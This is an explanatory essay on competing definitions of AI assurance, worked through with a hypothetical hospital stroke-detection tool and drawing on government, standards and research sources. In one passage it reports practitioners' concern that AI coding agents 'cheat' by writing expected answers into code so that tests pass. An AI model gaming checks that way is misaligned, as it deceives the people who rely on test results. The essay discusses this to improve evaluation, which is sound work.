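# What it means for an AI system to be assured: competing definitions and how to use them

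## What assurance is for, and the words used alongside it

AI assurance gives people good grounds for relying on an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Buyers and regulators act on the term, but governments, standards bodies, accountants, engineers and AI companies mean different things by it. Some mean the work of checking a system, while others mean the reasons for confidence that the checking produces, or the verdict at the end.

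To see why assurance is needed, suppose a hospital is thinking of buying software that reads brain scans and flags the ones that may show a stroke. Nobody at the hospital built the software. The vendor will not disclose how it works, and the staff could make little of the details if it did. Yet someone has to decide whether doctors should act on the flags. techUK, a British technology trade association, points out in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that most organisations buy AI rather than build it. It adds that investors now ask for assurance evidence before they invest, and that insurers weigh it when they decide on cover.

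### Trust, trustworthiness and two errors

Trustworthiness is a property of a system, the degree to which it merits reliance. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people work with automated machinery, define trust as a person's attitude, the expectation that something will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. Reliance is the act of depending on it. Trust and reliance usually go together, but an operator may trust an autopilot and have no time to switch it on.

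People can rely too much on automation, or they can reject automation that works. Parasuraman and Riley named these failures misuse and disuse in 1997, and researchers still use the terms. Lee and See recount how the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft, and how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Lee and See also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

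*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines trust as appropriate when the trustworthiness a person believes a system to have equals its actual trustworthiness. If belief is higher, the person over-trusts; if lower, the person under-trusts. In the hospital, over-trust means that nobody catches some strokes because the software did not flag them. Under-trust means that a radiologist reaches some strokes two hours late because the hospital turned down a good tool. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, counts both as problems in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). The harm from refusing a good system is easier to overlook because no accident report records it.

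Trust needs the right cause as well as the right level. Doctors might trust the stroke tool because its screens look polished. The tool may happen to be good, in which case their trust is deserved, but if an update halved its accuracy, the screens would look the same and the doctors would go on trusting it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls such trust unwarranted and proposes a test for it, which is to measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure again. If trust does not change, it was not based on the system's merits. Assurance should therefore make confidence rise and fall with what the system can do, rather than only raise it, and people should trust a poor system less after assurance than they did before.

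CDEI splits assurance into an information problem and a communication problem. Someone has to find out whether the system is trustworthy, and the people who will act on the answer have to get it in a form they can use. A 300-page test report that no one at the hospital can understand solves only the information problem.

### The parts of the decision

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues adopt the definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD): a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A model is one component of such a system. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) makes the same distinction between model and system in its *Glossary of Terms* (2024). In the stroke tool, the model turns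 a scan into a score between 0 and 1. The system also includes the threshold above which a score raises a flag, the software that fetches scans from the archive, and the screen where the flag appears. Raising the threshold will make the tool miss more strokes, even though the model has not changed. Test results for a model therefore cannot be applied to a system without further argument.

A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false, such as "it misses fewer than 10% of strokes in this hospital". Evidence is whatever someone offers to support the claim, such as test results, analyses, records or observations. The context of use is the purpose, users, inputs and operating conditions for which the claim holds. A miss rate that is tolerable when a radiologist reads every scan and the tool's flags only change the reading order could be intolerable if the hospital used the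 tool to choose which scans to leave unread.

Assurance also involves an assessor and a relying party. The assessor examines the evidence, and may be the developer (a first party), the customer (a second party) or someone independent of both (a third party). The relying party is whoever acts on the result. Here that means the hospital, its doctors, perhaps a regulator, and the patients, though nobody is likely to consult the patients.

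### Checking the stroke tool

Writers on assurance use half a dozen words for checking, often loosely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to clarify four of them in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline it hopes will become an international standard.

Evaluation, the broadest of these terms, covers any documented way of determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. The hospital is evaluating when it compares three vendors' products against its needs or interviews nurses who have used one of them. Testing is a method of evaluation that measures something using a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Suppose the developer runs the tool on 500 archived scans, 100 of which show a stroke. The tool flags 93 of those 100, and also 120 of the 400 scans that show none.

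Verification is checking whether a system meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires the tool to flag at least 90 of every 100 strokes and to answer within two minutes. The tool does both, so it passes. Its 120 false alarms do not count against it because the specification sets no limit on them.

Validation means checking whether the system does what its users need in its intended use. NIST notes that this, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the user. At the hospital, perhaps 5 scans in 100 show a stroke, so for every 100 scans the tool will raise about 28 false alarms and fewer than 5 true ones. Doctors on the night shift soon stop opening the flags. The tool has failed validation, even though it passed verification and the developer's test results were accurate.

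An audit is an examination against stated criteria. An auditor might ask who chose the 500 scans, whether any of them were also used to train the model, and whether the developer ran the test several times and reported the best run. NTIA uses the word only for independent evaluations and treats an audit as one tool of assurance. Kim and colleagues use "audit" for a search for faults in outcomes, mostly after release, while assurance also covers the development process, continues throughout a system's life and aims at improvement. They say they borrow this distinction from accounting, but accountants generally class an audit as one type of assurance service and treat advice on how to improve as consulting, which they do not count as assurance. Kim and colleagues say they chose the word "assurance" partly for its connotations, and they too accept that audits are a major part of it.

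CDEI defines certification as an independent body's attestation that a product, service, organisation or person has been tested against objective standards and met them. This attestation may be valuable to the hospital, but it covers only what the standard covers. If the standard doesn't address false alarms, a certified tool can still overwhelm the night shift with them. Certification is a form of conformity assessment, which includes any demonstration that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Accreditation is a check on the competence and impartiality of the bodies that test, inspect and certify.

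None of this vocabulary is final. In August 2026, NIST still listed the testing standard as a draft outline and opened another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for public comment.

### Three older uses of the word

According to the British government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the term "assurance" came to AI from accountancy, by way of fields such as cyber security and quality management. Shareholders own a company but don't run it. Its managers write the accounts and have reasons to make them flattering. An independent accountant examines the accounts against agreed criteria and gives a written opinion. The profession defines this arrangement by five elements. It guards against false or careless information from a party with an interest in it, so the accountant's independence matters a great deal. The opinion concerns the information, not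 the merits of the business. A company that loses money every year can receive a clean opinion, provided that its accounts show the losses.

Engineers worry instead about faults that nobody intended and nobody has noticed. The US Department of Defense defines software assurance as the level of confidence that software works only as intended and contains no vulnerabilities, planted or accidental. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an international standard for systems and software, similarly defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence. In safety-critical work such as aviation, failures may be so rare and so harmful that engineers cannot wait to collect enough data on them. They therefore reason from the design. They analyse what could go wrong, review the code, test the parts and sometimes prove properties mathematically. They may present this work as an assurance case, a structured argument that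 links a claim to its evidence. An engineer on the developer's own staff can write a good assurance case, because its strength depends on its reasons and not on an outsider's approval.

Security evaluators have to plan for intelligent attackers, who need only one way in, so good average behaviour counts for little. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of information technology products, a vendor states which protections its product provides, and an independent laboratory examines the product and its documents for grounds to believe the statement. The scheme protects buyers from both attackers and exaggeration by vendors. According to a 2021 survey cited in the British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), Common Criteria certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms avoided it because of the cost.

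### Why learned systems are hard to assure

Machine learning makes all of these practices harder, beginning with the engineer's. In a conventional program, an engineer can usually point to the lines of code that carry out a requirement, but a learned model has no such lines. Training adjusts a very large number of values until the outputs fit the examples, and the model's behaviour depends on all of those values together. NIST observes that training data can shape a model in inscrutable ways, including through interactions between individual examples, and that the data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. Engineers usually manage complexity by checking the parts one by one and then their connections, but this often does not work for learned models. NIST wrote in 2025 that formal verification of large models is not generally achievable either.

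Assurance therefore depends mostly on tests, and a test covers only a sample of situations. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions can differ from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and the two need separate calculations. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes guidance in which NIST made this distinction formal. Jacovi and colleagues add that a test justifies trust only if a system cannot pass it without having the ability in question. Systems that write software can pass tests without that ability in a way that older machinery did not. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one practitioner argued that evaluation must check whether AI agents are "cheating", for instance by writing the expected answers into the code so that the tests pass. Interviewees in business services also reported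 that people have to do the checking, and that this work is growing faster than their capacity to review. These are practitioners' impressions, not measurements, but they matter for any assurance scheme that relies on a final human review.

Incomplete specifications are a particular problem for the accountant's approach, because an opinion has to be given against criteria. The stroke tool's missing limit on false alarms is easy to add once someone notices it, but "treat patients fairly" is harder to specify. Jacovi and colleagues point out that there are several formal measures of fairness, that each captures a different aspect, and that no system can satisfy them all. CDEI therefore holds that nobody can formally guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair. The British government's 2024 guide states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The government's 2025 roadmap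 concedes that the technical standards for AI systems, and for those who assure them, are still being developed.

Systems and the conditions around them also change after release. The hospital buys a new scanner, the mix of patients shifts, the vendor ships an update, and some systems keep learning while in use. For this reason, NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound. This is a particular problem for security evaluations, because if certification takes most of a year, the certificate may describe a version that the vendor has already replaced.

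Knowledge of the system is also split among different parties. NIST notes that a model's developer understands the model but may never learn how resellers and end users use it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight. An outside assessor may start with neither kind of knowledge. Assurance providers told the British government that lack of access to information about systems was a barrier to their work, and the 2025 roadmap gives commercial confidentiality as one cause.

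Large conventional programs also have vague requirements and frequent updates, and NIST makes the same point about complex systems in general. The loss of a readable design is new and more serious, because it removes the kind of reasoning engineers relied on when testing was inconclusive.

### The choices that a definition has to make

Anyone who defines AI assurance has to take a position on these questions, openly or by default:

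- Is assurance an activity, the grounds for confidence that the activity yields, or a verdict on those grounds?
- What does it apply to: a model, a whole system or the organisation behind it, and a general quality such as trustworthiness or one stated claim in one context of use?
- Whom must it convince, and may the developer supply it or only an independent assessor?
- How much confidence is enough? Some proposals grade it, among them *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which has four levels for the most advanced systems.
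- How long does it last, and which changes to the system or its surroundings bring it to an end?

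## Deciding what kind of thing assurance is: an activity, grounds for confidence, or a verdict

If the vendor of the stroke tool tells the hospital that the tool comes with assurance, the vendor could mean that its engineers have done certain work on the tool, that they have good reasons to believe it performs as described, or that someone with authority has looked at those reasons and accepted them. Published definitions support all three readings. A hospital that guesses wrong may mistake a record of the engineers' work for evidence that the tool performs as described.

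### Assurance as work that people do

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, uses "assurance" to mean an activity. Its *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) defines it as "a process for discovering, assessing, and managing risk" throughout a system's life, "so that it operates effectively to the benefit of its stakeholders". The process has four steps. A team first identifies what could go wrong with the system in its particular setting. It then estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and ranks the risks in light of the system's mission. Third, it measures the important risks by testing. Finally, it reduces, avoids, shares or transfers them, and repeats the process until the remaining risk is acceptable. The team records the findings in an assurance plan, which it keeps up to date. The plan also covers who will monitor the system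 after release and which changes should restart the process.

MITRE tried this on a prototype hospital robot that finds a patient's room, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record. The team identified mistaking one patient for another and getting lost as especially serious hazards. They redesigned the software so that a mix-up would require a series of unlikely, independent failures, and they added a separate indoor positioning system to check the robot's location. On the next pass they listed 58 risks for the finished robot, tested it in simulation and with human participants, and judged the risks adequately controlled. They also wrote protocols for looking after the robot in service but did not carry them out in the pilot. Much of this work was ordinary engineering, but MITRE's definition of assurance includes making the robot safer as well as finding out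 how safe it is.

Kim and colleagues chose another activity definition for their third-party framework, the "techniques, activities, and processes" by which people evaluate and assure the properties they expect of an AI system or its components, at every stage of its life. They took it from *An Overview of AI Assurance for Transportation* (2024), a short US Department of Transportation white paper by Yu, Lochrane and colleagues, which cites no earlier source for it. The definition is circular because it explains assurance as assuring properties. The examples help more. Yu and colleagues list verification, validation and safety analysis, but also monitors that check a vehicle's software while it runs and guards that permit only safe functions, and their framework includes the emergency stop. A guard changes what the vehicle does, so here too assuring a property partly means bringing it about.

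Defining assurance as an activity makes it easy to promise. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes one such promise. In June 2026, the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department committed itself to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", a promise it could keep whatever the tests showed.

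### Assurance as what the work leaves behind

Engineers more often use "assurance" to mean a result. The current international vocabulary for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The definition is unchanged from the 2019 edition, which NIST quotes in its glossary of security terms.

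Grounds are evidence and the reasoning that makes it relevant. Confidence is justified when the evidence warrants it, so a doctor's confidence doesn't qualify if it comes from liking the tool's polished screens. According to a note to the definition, assurance is always about a claim. On this view, assurance of the stroke tool requires grounds for a particular claim, such as a miss rate below 10%, rather than for the tool in general.

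NIST's glossary collects definitions of assurance from several US government documents. One calls it a "measure of confidence", and several others use "grounds for confidence" without the word "justified". A separate entry, NIST's *System Assurance*, defines it as "the justified confidence". The difference matters because confidence is a state of mind, while grounds are something other people can inspect. If the only engineer who understood the tests leaves the company, her confidence goes with her, but her colleagues can still inspect the grounds if she wrote them down. SEBoK's *System Assurance (glossary)*, an entry in an online reference work on systems engineering, quotes a 2010 NATO definition that also equates assurance with justified confidence, and adds that people reach this confidence through "a planned, systematic set of multi-disciplinary activities". Attempts to include both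 the work and its result in one definition therefore predate the current interest in AI.

NTIA's glossary defines AI assurance in a way similar to ISO, as "the product of a set of informational and evaluative practices" that can give justified confidence that a system operates in a trustworthy fashion in its context, and as claimed. "Product" is vaguer than "grounds", and could cover a test report, a certificate or the confidence itself. NTIA credits the ISO standard, the CDEI roadmap and a comment from MITRE, which had described AI assurance as "a lifecycle process that provides justified confidence" in a system. That description included both the work and its result, but by June 2024 MITRE had removed justified confidence from its definition and described assurance as a process.

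Robbins and colleagues define assurance as a process, but they also use the word for the result when they tell teams to repeat the process "until the desired level of assurance is achieved". Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Assurance Landscape*, also from MITRE, repeat the process definition and explain that the term comes from both software assurance and quality assurance. Quality assurance is largely about how people work, while software assurance is about confidence in what they have made. These two origins may be why writers switch between the two meanings without noticing.

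### The structure of an assurance case

Grounds for confidence must be arranged before anyone can judge them, and an assurance case does this. The part of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) on assurance cases defines one as an auditable artefact that makes a "convincing and sound argument" for a claim. The argument must rest on tangible evidence and applies in a stated context. A very short assurance case for the stroke tool might run as follows.

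- **Context:** the hospital's night shift, with its present scanner and the current version of the tool, and a radiologist who still reads every scan.
- **Claim:** the tool misses fewer than 10% of strokes in this hospital.
- **Evidence:** in a test on archived scans, the tool flagged 93 of the 100 that showed a stroke.
- **Argument:** the archived scans came from the same model of scanner and from similar patients, the vendor used none of them in training, and the hospital will install the version that the vendor tested. The tool should therefore do about as well here as it did in the test.

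Each step in the argument is a further claim that needs its own evidence. The vendor's records could show which scans went into training, and the hospital could compare its patients' ages and types of stroke with those in the archive. The standard's term for reasoning that nobody has yet filled in is an "undeveloped argument", and a case that contains one is incomplete. Under the standard, each item of evidence should also come with its scope, its uncertainty and the assumptions behind it. If the archived scans cover only adults, for example, they are poor evidence about children.

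People are most likely to neglect the argument. Richard and colleagues describe what happens when each part is missing. Claims without evidence give no basis for confidence. If there are no claims, testers collect evidence that satisfies a procedure but doesn't help anyone decide. If there are claims and evidence but no sound argument connecting them, the result is "the appearance of assurance". In the stroke test, for example, 93 out of 100 would look just as impressive if the vendor had trained the tool on those scans.

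Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing and evaluation practices and concluded that the argument is the weakest part of assurance for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with tools and memory. An agent that stores what it learns is no longer quite the system that testers examined a week earlier, even if nobody has updated it. The test data may be good, but it is hard to explain why they still apply.

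The standard's definition takes the word "sound" from logic, where a sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion must be true. Taken literally, this means that an argument for a false claim is never an assurance case. It also means that a reviewer cannot tell whether a document is an assurance case until she knows whether its claim is true, which is what she wanted the document to help her decide. The rest of the standard is less strict. It allows for doubt about the inference, the context and the evidence, and says a case should state the confidence it supports. It also sets no requirements for the quality of the contents, so a team can follow the prescribed structure exactly and fill it with poor evidence.

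### A verdict, and a vocabulary that joins all three

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, adds the verdict. It defines "assured" as "a state in which relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence" in the system's top-level claim "and have accepted its top-level assurance case". The top-level claim, which is the same for every system, is that within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Teams then break this down into more specific claims.

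The work and the grounds each have their own name in the framework, so the three meanings no longer compete for one word.

| Term | Meaning in the framework | For the stroke tool |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance process | Managing risk, ensuring effectiveness and applying the department's ethical principles, in order to establish and maintain assurance | The tests, reviews and monitoring |
| Assurance | Grounds for sufficient confidence in the top-level claim | The test results and the reasons to expect similar results in the hospital |
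| Assurance claim | A statement in which stakeholders must have sufficient confidence | "It misses fewer than 10% of strokes in this hospital" |
| Assurance case | A structured argument, with evidence, demonstrating that a claim is true | The document that connects 93 out of 100 with the hospital's own patients |
| Assurance plan | A record of how the team will establish assurance and build the top-level case | A test schedule, a list of reviewers and a rule for retesting after updates |
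| Assured | The state that follows when stakeholders are confident and accept the case | The hospital's reviewers have read the case and accepted it |

The process has three phases. In the first, people prepare by describing the need and the system, writing down the claims, deciding what evidence would support them, and agreeing how reviewers will accept or reject the case. This is when the hospital could notice that nobody has set a limit on false alarms.

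The team then establishes assurance by testing the system, analysing the results, fixing problems and checking that the fixes worked. Early rounds may be exploratory, and later ones test the system in realistic conditions. The team adds the evidence to the assurance case and continues until the stakeholders accept the case for the top-level claim, and the system is assured only at that point.

Maintaining assurance after release involves monitoring the system, controlling its versions, dealing with incidents, and reassessing it both at intervals and after a major change or the discovery of an unexpected risk. Kapusta and colleagues make assurance depend on the system staying within its scope and remaining effective, and on its risks remaining acceptable. The ISO vocabulary is less useful here because it leaves out continuously operated and managed services, which is how many companies now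 supply AI.

The vocabulary is not entirely consistent. Kapusta and colleagues refer to "sufficient" confidence rather than ISO's "justified" confidence, and an official may have enough confidence to sign without enough evidence to justify it. Their definition of an assurance case is stricter, because it requires the case to demonstrate that the claim is true. Under that definition, a bad argument is arguably not an assurance case, even if stakeholders accept it. In one passage they also write that the claims "constitute the system's assurance", although an unsupported claim does not provide grounds for confidence.

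### Trying the answers on four situations

The differences show when the work, the evidence and the verdict come apart.

A vendor might carry out every step it had planned and find, in the final test, that the tool misses 25 of 100 strokes, so the reviewers reject it. Under the Department of Transportation's definition, this vendor has done assurance well, because it found out something important before any patient was harmed. But there are no grounds for confidence in the claim, and no favourable verdict. MITRE's definition is harder to apply. The vendor has carried out assurance if "so that it operates effectively" states the purpose of the process, but not if it states a result that the process must produce. MITRE also expects a team to keep improving the system before release, so it might say that this vendor stopped too early.

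Now suppose the tool would miss only 2% of the hospital's strokes, but nobody has tested it. It lacks assurance under all three answers. A system can therefore be safe without being assured, and a hospital that rejects the tool for lack of evidence is not claiming that it is dangerous.

In the next case the evidence is good. The vendor tested the tool on fresh scans from a similar hospital, the argument is careful and the reviewers accept it. Over the following year the tool misses 14% of strokes. Perhaps the patients changed, or the test sample was lucky. A tool that misses 10% of strokes in the long run would miss seven or fewer out of 100 about one time in five. The assurance work was done, and the confidence was justified at the time, because a well-supported belief can still be false. The verdict also stood until the failures were discovered. After that, Kapusta and colleagues would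 no longer count the system as assured unless someone dealt with the problem. Only the strict reading of a "sound" argument implies that the hospital never had an assurance case.

Finally, suppose the vendor tested the tool on its training scans, reported the 93 out of 100, and didn't say where the scans came from. The hospital's reviewers found the case convincing and accepted it. This meets the activity definitions, because the vendor did carry out testing and review, and those definitions set no minimum quality. It also meets the requirement for "assured", because the stakeholders have confidence and have accepted the case. But the grounds for that confidence are missing, because a score on training scans doesn't show how well the tool performs on new ones.

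| Situation | Assured, if assurance is an activity? | If it is grounds? | If it is a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor followed the process, but the test results were bad | Yes | No | No |
| The tool is safe, but nobody has evidence | No | No | No |
| The evidence was sound, but the tool failed later | Yes | Yes, until the failures came to light | Yes, until the failures came to light |
| Stakeholders are confident on poor evidence | Yes | No | Yes |

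The last row matters most to a relying party. In Kapusta and colleagues' vocabulary, the tool in that row is assured but has no assurance, unless its case doesn't count as a case at all. A tool can also have assurance without being assured, if its vendor has a strong case that no one has read yet. The grounds for confidence matter more to a patient or a doctor than the verdict does, so the word "assurance" is best reserved for the grounds. The activity can be called the assurance process, as it is in the framework, and the verdict can be called acceptance.

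### Why each answer has its defenders

People who run programmes have good reason to define assurance as an activity, because they can schedule tests, reviews and a monitoring contract, but not justified confidence. Robbins and colleagues describe how a government programme office might have vendors and users look for risks together, arrange independent tests, and pay for monitoring after release. A process can also be useful before it is complete. In MITRE's pilots, the report from the first step alone, which described the system and its main assurance needs, helped people deal with problems early. That report would not count as assurance under a definition that covers only grounds or a verdict.

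The best objection is that people can follow a process faithfully and still miss what matters. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, gives an example from conventional software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an updated configuration file, and a flaw in it caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. As Shaw paraphrases the company's first account, it had validated its last code release in February, the code had run well for months, and it had released only data that night. The fault was in that data, which the company had not thought needed the same check as the code.

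Shaw also retells the story of Pacific islanders who, after the Second World War, marched in formation and built bamboo control towers to bring back the supply planes. They had copied what they could see, but they couldn't see the logistics behind the flights. She uses the story to illustrate hidden context, but it also applies to assurance, because a company can copy another's review meetings and templates without the expertise that made them work.

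Kim and colleagues concede that they have not shown that a better process causes better outcomes. They rely on the widely accepted premise that design and governance shape how a system behaves, and say that proper validation would take long studies across several fields. In response, they propose assessing the process and the outcomes together, since each is an incomplete signal of quality. That is sensible, but it is a large concession, because a record of the process that is convincing only alongside evidence of results has become part of the grounds for confidence.

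Defining assurance as grounds for confidence suits people who were not there when the work was done. A regulator can't be expected to take the engineers' word and needs material to inspect. NTIA treats assurance as an input to accountability, which regulators, courts and markets then enforce. A judge could examine a test record years after the engineers had moved on. Whoever writes an assurance case can also adapt it to its readers. ISO/IEC/IEEE note that a case for regulators may differ from one for the developers of a service, even when the underlying system is the same.

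One objection is that grounds never settle anything on their own. The ISO definition requires justified confidence but includes no test of when confidence is justified, and readers of an assurance case must judge for themselves whether the evidence is sufficient. One radiologist may be satisfied with 100 archived strokes and another may want 1,000. But they at least know what they disagree about. The sceptic can point to the small sample, or question whether results from the archive will hold in the hospital, and the vendor can answer with more data. A completed checklist or a signature gives her nothing so definite to dispute. Someone still has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but stating the grounds makes that decision easier to check.

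Treating assurance as a verdict appeals to people who have to authorise use, such as a commander or hospital director who needs a yes or a no by a certain date. Kapusta and colleagues also want faster approval. In their account, the offices responsible for safety, cyber security and ethics review systems separately, and developers rerun tests or write slightly different reports for each. A single assurance case with explicit approval points could save much of that effort. It might also catch problems that separate reviews could miss, such as a deceptive sensor input that makes a robot move dangerously, which the security testers and the safety board could each regard as outside their remit.

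But officials accept systems for reasons other than evidence. Richard and colleagues separate evaluators' judgement from the decision to field a system, in which an authority also weighs operational need, cost and schedule. A commander might reasonably accept a poorly tested system because the alternative is worse. If the system is then labelled "assured", the next unit may assume that evidence justified a decision the commander made out of urgency. The Department of Defense framework allows this, because it sets no thresholds for performance or risk and calls for developers to establish the criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence.

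Kapusta and colleagues argue that a single threshold for acceptance would make little sense for both a logistics planner and an autonomous aircraft. They expect everyone from testers to senior officials to be able to see how the claims are justified and what data supports them. Acceptance also depends on continued oversight, so a later reassessment can reverse it. These requirements protect people who can read the case, but a hospital that sees only the word "assured" in a vendor's brochure is not protected until it asks who accepted the case, for what use and which version, and whether it may read the case.

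## Deciding what is being assured: a list of good properties or a stated claim

Grounds for confidence have to support some particular belief. The stroke tool's vendor could offer grounds for believing that the tool is good in general (accurate, fair, explainable and so on), or that it misses fewer than 10% of strokes on this hospital's night shift. Some published definitions of AI assurance list the qualities a system should have. Others refer only to a claim, which someone has to write for each system and each use.

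### A definition with eight properties

*A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) defines assurance as a process "applied at all stages of the AI engineering lifecycle" for "ensuring" that a system's outcomes have eight properties. Later writers, including Ward and colleagues, have drawn on this list. The survey explains some of these properties, and four months later *Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance* (Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh, 2021) added a glossary.

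| Phrase in the definition | How its writers explain it | A difficulty for the stroke tool |
|---|---|---|
| All lifecycle stages | Development, manufacturing, deployment and operations | The hospital arrives after the vendor has finished most of them |
| Valid | Satisfies specified requirements | The requirements set no limit on false alarms |
| Verified | Each phase of development meets the conditions set at its start | Only the vendor has those records |
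| Data-driven | No explanation | A tool built from neurologists' written rules might not qualify |
| Trustworthy | Confidence that a decision is reliable and could have come from a human | A tool that finds strokes no radiologist can see might not qualify |
| Explainable to a layman | Ordinary people can understand the algorithm and its rationale | The layman could be a patient, a nurse or a hospital manager |
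| Ethical in its context | Able to take account of right and wrong | Moving one patient's scan up the queue makes another patient wait |
| Unbiased in its learning | Free of systematic prejudice from wrong assumptions or inputs | The archive may contain few scans of young patients |
| Fair to its users | Output reflects the whole population | The users are doctors, but errors harm patients |

Two of these entries are odd. The survey covers expert systems, which people build by writing rules, so "data-driven" seems to exclude part of the field that the definition is meant to cover. The entry for trustworthiness defines it as a kind of confidence rather than a property of the system, and takes its standard from the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. That standard seems a poor fit for the stroke tool, which a hospital would buy partly to catch what tired humans miss.

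Batarseh and colleagues wrote the definition after reviewing research from 1985 to 2021, which they call a "tangled landscape of conflicting approaches". They made it generic so that it would apply to every branch of AI and every field of use. They concluded from earlier definitions that the data and the algorithm are the most important components, and they call these the definition's two pillars. But they add that people should evaluate outcomes at the level of the whole system, where the decision or action takes place.

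The definition covers both how people build a system and what the system does. Kim and colleagues found that few resources for evaluating AI address both.

### Problems with the list

To ensure something is to make certain of it, which no test can do. A result of 93 strokes out of 100 supports the belief that the tool will do well next year, but doesn't guarantee it. Kaas, of the University of York's Institute for Safe Autonomy, asks whether someone who calls an AI system safe is claiming to know it or only to believe it. If assurance requires knowledge, one later failure could show that the hospital never had assurance. "Ensuring" might only mean "trying to ensure", but then a vendor that tried and still produced a biased tool could satisfy the definition. Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh seem to intend the stronger meaning, because they want developers to assure users that an algorithm will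 perform "as intended and without failure".

All eight properties must also hold at once. If the hospital were 95% sure of each one and the properties were independent, it could be only about 66% sure of all eight. The true figure is probably higher because the properties are related. A biased tool is unlikely to be fair, for example, and an invalid one is hardly trustworthy. But nobody can calculate the figure without first defining where one property ends and the next begins.

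Some of the properties can conflict, and so can different measures of fairness. If the tool flags 93% of strokes and 30% of other scans in every age group, it is fair by one common measure. Among 1,000 patients over 65, perhaps 100 have had a stroke. The tool would flag 93 of them and 270 other patients, so about one flag in four would be correct. Among 1,000 younger patients, perhaps 20 have had a stroke, and only about one flag in 17 would be correct. Flags would be much less reliable for younger patients, which is unfair by another common measure. The vendor could raise the threshold for younger patients to make their flags more reliable, but the tool would then miss more of their strokes.

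Explainability can conflict with usefulness too. *AI and the path to envelopment* points out that some beneficial uses of AI depend on models whose reasoning nobody can follow. It recommends restricting these models to environments where they can do their job without harming people, rather than requiring them to be transparent. Under the eight-property definition, such a system would lack assurance however well its environment contained it.

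The definition also sets no thresholds. Batarseh and colleagues acknowledge this at the end of the survey, where they list "what is a valid system?" and when to stop testing among the questions researchers still have to answer. Until someone answers those questions, a hospital cannot use the definition to accept or reject a tool.

Batarseh and colleagues mistakenly write in their survey that people have rarely applied the term "assurance" to conventional software engineering. The eighth annual Conference on Computer Assurance, held in June 1993, drew more than 130 participants, according to Wallace and Lennon (1993), in *Conference Report*. Speakers discussed formal proof, software safety and ways of assigning probabilities to risks in secure databases. NIST's glossary entry for *software assurance* includes a NASA standard's definition of the term as a "planned and systematic set of activities"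 to ensure that software processes and products conform to requirements. NASA's definition also uses "ensure", but an engineer can check conformity to written requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, begin with the principles of "classical assurance" for computer-based systems before considering how they apply to AI.

The error matters because the older practice had already dealt with part of the problem. *Software Assurance Measurement* (Woody and Ellison, 2017) describes measuring a product's assurance as it works within a specific system. It calls for evidence that the requirements are right and evidence that the finished product meets them, and a list of good properties doesn't provide for either.

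The list is easier to defend as an agenda of questions to ask. A vendor that writes its own claims will choose ones it can support. If it offers only an overall miss rate, a hospital that sees "fair" on the list can ask whose strokes the tool misses. Each field can then decide what fairness requires there. Batarseh and colleagues propose something similar, a roadmap that divides assurance by domain, branch of AI and goal, and they found that the most successful methods in their survey each served one goal and one branch. But used this way, the generic definition is an outline for more specific definitions that other people have yet to write, so it doesn't give the stroke tool a standard to meet.

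### A probability and an operating envelope

The same research group soon added detail to the outline. VT-ARC's *RFI Response* (2021), a submission to NIST from Virginia Tech's applied research corporation, quotes the second 2021 paper at length. It also gives an alternative definition of AI assurance as the probability that a system "functions only as intended and is free of vulnerabilities" throughout its life. It keeps the eight properties, but presents them as results of the activities that lead to high assurance. In two places, it replaces "fair to its users" with fair to its "stakeholders", which would include the patients.

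The new definition closely follows the Department of Defense's wording for software assurance, except that "probability" replaces "level of confidence". A probability can be high or low, so a buyer could at least set a minimum. But the probability has to be for something specific, such as one scan or a year of scans. If the tool makes an error on one scan in 1,000, and the errors are independent, the probability that it works as intended is 99.9% for a single scan and about 1 in 22,000 for a year of 10,000 scans. It is also unclear whether the probability describes the tool or people's knowledge of it. If it describes the tool, even an untested tool could have high assurance.

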